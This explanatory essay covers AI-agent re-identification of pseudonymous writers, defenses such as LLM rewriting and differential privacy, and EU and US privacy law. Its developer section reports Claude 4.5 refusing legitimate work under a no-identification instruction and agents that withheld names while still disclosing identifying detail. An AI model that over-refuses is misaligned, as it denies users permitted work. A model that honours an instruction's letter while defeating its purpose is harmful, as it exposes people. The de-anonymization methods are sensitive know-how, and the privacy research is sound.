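A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a utility company asks its employees whether they have a condition that affects driving. Each employee tosses a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People with a condition say yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for people without one. The ratio of these rates is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

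If Nora's manager thought there was a 10% chance that she had such a condition, seeing her "yes" would raise it to 25%. Her answer can at most triple the odds, whatever else the manager knows about her. The utility can still estimate how many employees have a condition. If 100 have it, about 300 will say yes, and the utility can work backward from 300 to 100. But the estimate will often be off by 25 people or more, and protection weakens with every question. Answers to two such questions about the same condition could multiply the odds by as much as 9.

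Neither k-anonymity nor differential privacy suits free text. Nora's posts have no columns to make less precise, and her *k* is already 1 because nobody else has written the same nine years of posts. Differential privacy would require the published posts to be almost the same as if somebody else had written them, which would remove what makes them worth reading.

Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured this loss in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They took 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group, rewrote them in several ways and had three agents try again. At the strictest setting of a differentially private method, the agents found nobody, but none of the information the researchers wanted to keep could be recovered. Even that setting offered only a weak guarantee, because ε was 10 for each word or part of a word,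 which allows the probability of a given output to differ between inputs by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### Rewriting text with language models

Most publishers of text use software that masks names, places, dates and other set categories, but indirect clues such as the "hook turn" survive it. Staab and colleagues propose using two language models instead. One tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used, and the other rewrites those passages. The process repeats until the first model can infer nothing or a set number of rounds is reached. From the original text of 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the known attributes. It inferred 66.3% after a commercial tool masked the text, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. A model that rewrote without this feedback did about ten percentage points worse.

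Rewriting removed precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of cities but still 46.1% of countries. This still helps someone like Nora, because a search of the voter register needs her city. Some inferences remained possible because they came from a post's topic. A post about shades of lipstick suggests that the writer is a woman, even with every mention of the writer's sex removed.

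Fifty judges found the rewritten texts far more readable than the masked ones. Each round with GPT-4 cost under $0.035 per comment. If Nora has written 3,000 comments, five rounds could cost up to $525, while an agent's attempt to name her costs $1 to $4. Cheaper open models did almost as well as GPT-4, which narrows this difference in cost.

An agent may still find a person even when it infers fewer attributes. Li and colleagues tested this. The table shows how many of the 53 interviews each of the three agents could still match, and how much useful information remained, measured by combinations of facts about a person's background and what they said.

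| Method | Interviews still matched | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking set categories | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

Staab and colleagues' method looks for eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation. AURA, Li and colleagues' own system, first has an agent with web search look for anything else in the interview that might identify the speaker, such as an unusual project. It then rewrites only the risky passages. When AURA was restricted to the eight attributes, the agents matched 3 to 14 interviews, so most of its extra protection came from the wider search.

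It offers no formal guarantee. By the rule of thumb used earlier, finding no matches among 53 interviews is consistent with a true match rate of up to about 6%. Newer agents may also notice clues that these three missed, and a publisher can't take back a dataset once people have downloaded it.

An average can hide this problem. Wen and Li tested 12 combinations of models and settings on 143 of their artificial interviews. Masking lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one of the 12 combinations still found the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. An outsider who tries several models won't always know which answer to believe, but many models' confidence scores are a good guide to whether their answers are right.

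Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the models' average accuracy to 34.2%. It protected only 44 of the 143 people against all the models, partly because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. It also puts invented facts into research data and could lead an outsider to a real person who happens to match them.

### Model developers

A developer can instruct a model not to identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested such an instruction on its small artificial tables. Each cell in the table below gives the result without the instruction, then with it. The task score measures how well the model completed its assigned task, from 0 to 1.

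| Request and measure | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis: person identified | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Harmless analysis: task score | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a particular person: person identified | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |
| Find a particular person: task score | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction worked well against identification that nobody asked for. If the utility gave it to an agent analyzing the anonymous safety survey, the agent would be much less likely to name Nora by accident. But Claude 4.5 often refused legitimate work too. Comparing two files on the same people can be legitimate, for example when a shop checks whether its reviewers bought anything.

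This is harder with real interviews and web search. In Wen and Li's test, a similar instruction lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. Two models stopped naming anyone, but Llama 4 Maverick became slightly more accurate. When agents withheld a name, they had already found it in 37% of cases and still described the person in detail in 58%. One gave the person's field, post and two employers, which would be enough for most readers to find the name.

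Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals or monitoring can stop a determined outsider. Their system summarizes profiles, searches for similar ones and ranks the results. Each step looks like ordinary work that a recruiter might request, so a developer who judges each request separately would have to refuse many harmless ones to block the few harmful ones.

Monitoring an account over time could reveal more, because a broker would have to run thousands of profiles through the account, though Nora's manager would need to run only one. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since the developer has to keep and examine what they ask.

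Neither measure applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Two of the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's main test used such models, so if the large companies made their rules stricter, some outsiders would switch to other tools and continue.

### What individuals can do

Nora has the most control over links she hasn't created yet. If she wants to write about epilepsy, she could open a separate account with an unrelated username and never mention kites, pumps or Calder Mills there. Lermen and colleagues' film test suggests that this helps, because their system rarely linked accounts that had discussed only one film in common.

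The cost is that a new account has no friends or reputation. It also becomes less safe the more she posts.

Cleaning up saltmarsh_kite would be less effective, because long histories repeat the same clues and archives may keep the deleted posts anyway.

Changing her professional profile may help her more, since a stranger would probably use it to get from her posts to her address. If she removed her city and the year of her degree, it would be harder to connect the profile to her forum posts and to pick out the right Nora Vesely on the register, but recruiters would also find her less easily.

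Nora can also ask data brokers to delete her entry. This makes a ready-made profile harder to buy, but she has to find each broker, and a broker may add the entry again from the next copy of the voter register. Removal also doesn't stop an agent that works from the original sources, since it doesn't need a broker's profile.

### When data count as personal in the EU

Individual precautions offer little protection against a company that collects millions of profiles, which is one reason Paleka and colleagues call for legal limits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organizations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A recent case concerned whether the same text can be personal data for one organization but not for another.

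After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments, and the EU's data protection supervisor agreed.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) made three main points:

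- An opinion always relates to the person who holds it, so a regulator doesn't have to examine its content or effects to establish that.
- Pseudonymized data are not personal data for everybody in every case. They may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the organization that collected the data could tell about them at the time. The SRB knew who had commented, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

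*Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, describes the ruling as explicitly confirming a "relative" approach to personal data. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

If Nora's forum were in the EU, her posts would be personal data for the forum's owner, because the owner has her email address. A company that received the posts without the address might argue that it couldn't identify her. That argument gets weaker as identification gets cheaper.

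The law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), which would have written a relative test into the definition of personal data. In October 2026 the member states agreed on their own position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which would keep the current definition and clarify the rules on pseudonymization (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing definition still applies (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

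The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover a stalker who compiles a dossier on a former partner and shows it to nobody. Criminal law has to cover that case.

### Broker and address laws in the United States

American privacy law often protects particular groups of people or regulates particular kinds of company. Minkus and colleagues endorsed legal scholar Ira Rubinstein's broader idea that people should be able to see, correct and remove the voter data that companies sell about them, much as they can with credit reports.

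California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, requires data brokers to register with the state, which runs a platform where residents can send one deletion request to every registered broker. From August 2026, brokers must check the platform at least every 45 days, delete what they hold on the people who have asked, and keep deleting new data about them. Brokers face a fine of $200 a day for each request they ignore.

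This removes much of the work of finding each broker. But California's definition of personal information excludes what is lawfully available from government records and much of what people make public themselves, so a broker may be able to keep an address from an open register. Inferred attributes may get more protection, because California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inference about someone can be personal information even when it comes from public sources. The law also doesn't apply to a private person who runs an agent.

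A 2020 New Jersey statute, Daniel's Law, lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their close relatives demand that a company or person stop disclosing their home address. The recipient has ten business days to comply, and each violation can cost $1,000. The law followed an attack in July 2020, when a lawyer who had compiled a dossier on the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband.

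In 2024 Atlas Data Privacy, a company to which thousands of people covered by the law had assigned their claims, sued more than 100 businesses under it. The businesses argued that the law violates the First Amendment because publishing a true address is speech. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2024, and the businesses appealed. An assessor should check the state of the litigation before relying on the law.

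Daniel's Law can also restrict reporting. A journalist in New Brunswick, New Jersey, learned that the city's police director lived about two hours away, and obtained the address through a public records request. After the director invoked the law, the journalist sued for the right to publish the address. The state's supreme court ruled against the journalist in 2025, reasoning that a story could name the town without giving the street address. That seems sensible in this case, but a reporter investigating who owns a particular house might need the exact address.

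A 2022 federal act named after Anderl protects federal judges' addresses, and a 2024 act bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to certain foreign adversaries. Two broader proposals did not become law. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have created a national way to opt out of data brokers, but it expired without a vote in either chamber. The House passed a bill that year to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up.

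### Whether to ban re-identification

A law could also forbid the linking itself. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified them. The act provides defenses for journalism and academic work in the public interest. People who test whether de-identification works also have a defense if they meet conditions that include reporting their findings promptly, within 72 hours where feasible.

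A ban on re-identification could hide weaknesses in released data unless it includes defenses for researchers. Sweeney, Narayanan and Shmatikov, and Li all exposed weaknesses that the publishers had missed. If researchers need a publisher's permission, a publisher that has made a mistake has a reason to refuse. In 2016 the Australian government proposed a re-identification offense soon after university researchers found a flaw in health data it had published. Researchers objected that the bill would punish people for reporting such flaws, and it lapsed in 2019.

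Researchers can often get ground truth without exposing anyone, so many tests don't need an exemption. But those tests couldn't have shown that Anthropic's actual interviews exposed some of the scientists in them.

Journalists sometimes need to identify the person behind an account, such as when an official secretly uses one to attack critics. Others can use the same methods to identify a journalist's source. A public-interest exemption handles both cases better than one that covers anyone who claims to be a reporter, but honest reporters cannot know in advance whether a court will agree that their work qualifies.

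Bans are also hard to enforce. Researchers publish their methods and companies keep records, but a stalker can link two accounts at home without anyone finding out. A law like Britain's probably wouldn't protect saltmarsh_kite, because no organization ever de-identified Nora's posts.

Laws against harmful uses avoid some of these problems. A rule against punishing employees who report contamination would apply no matter how Nora's manager had found the account. Nora would still have to show that the manager knew the posts were hers.
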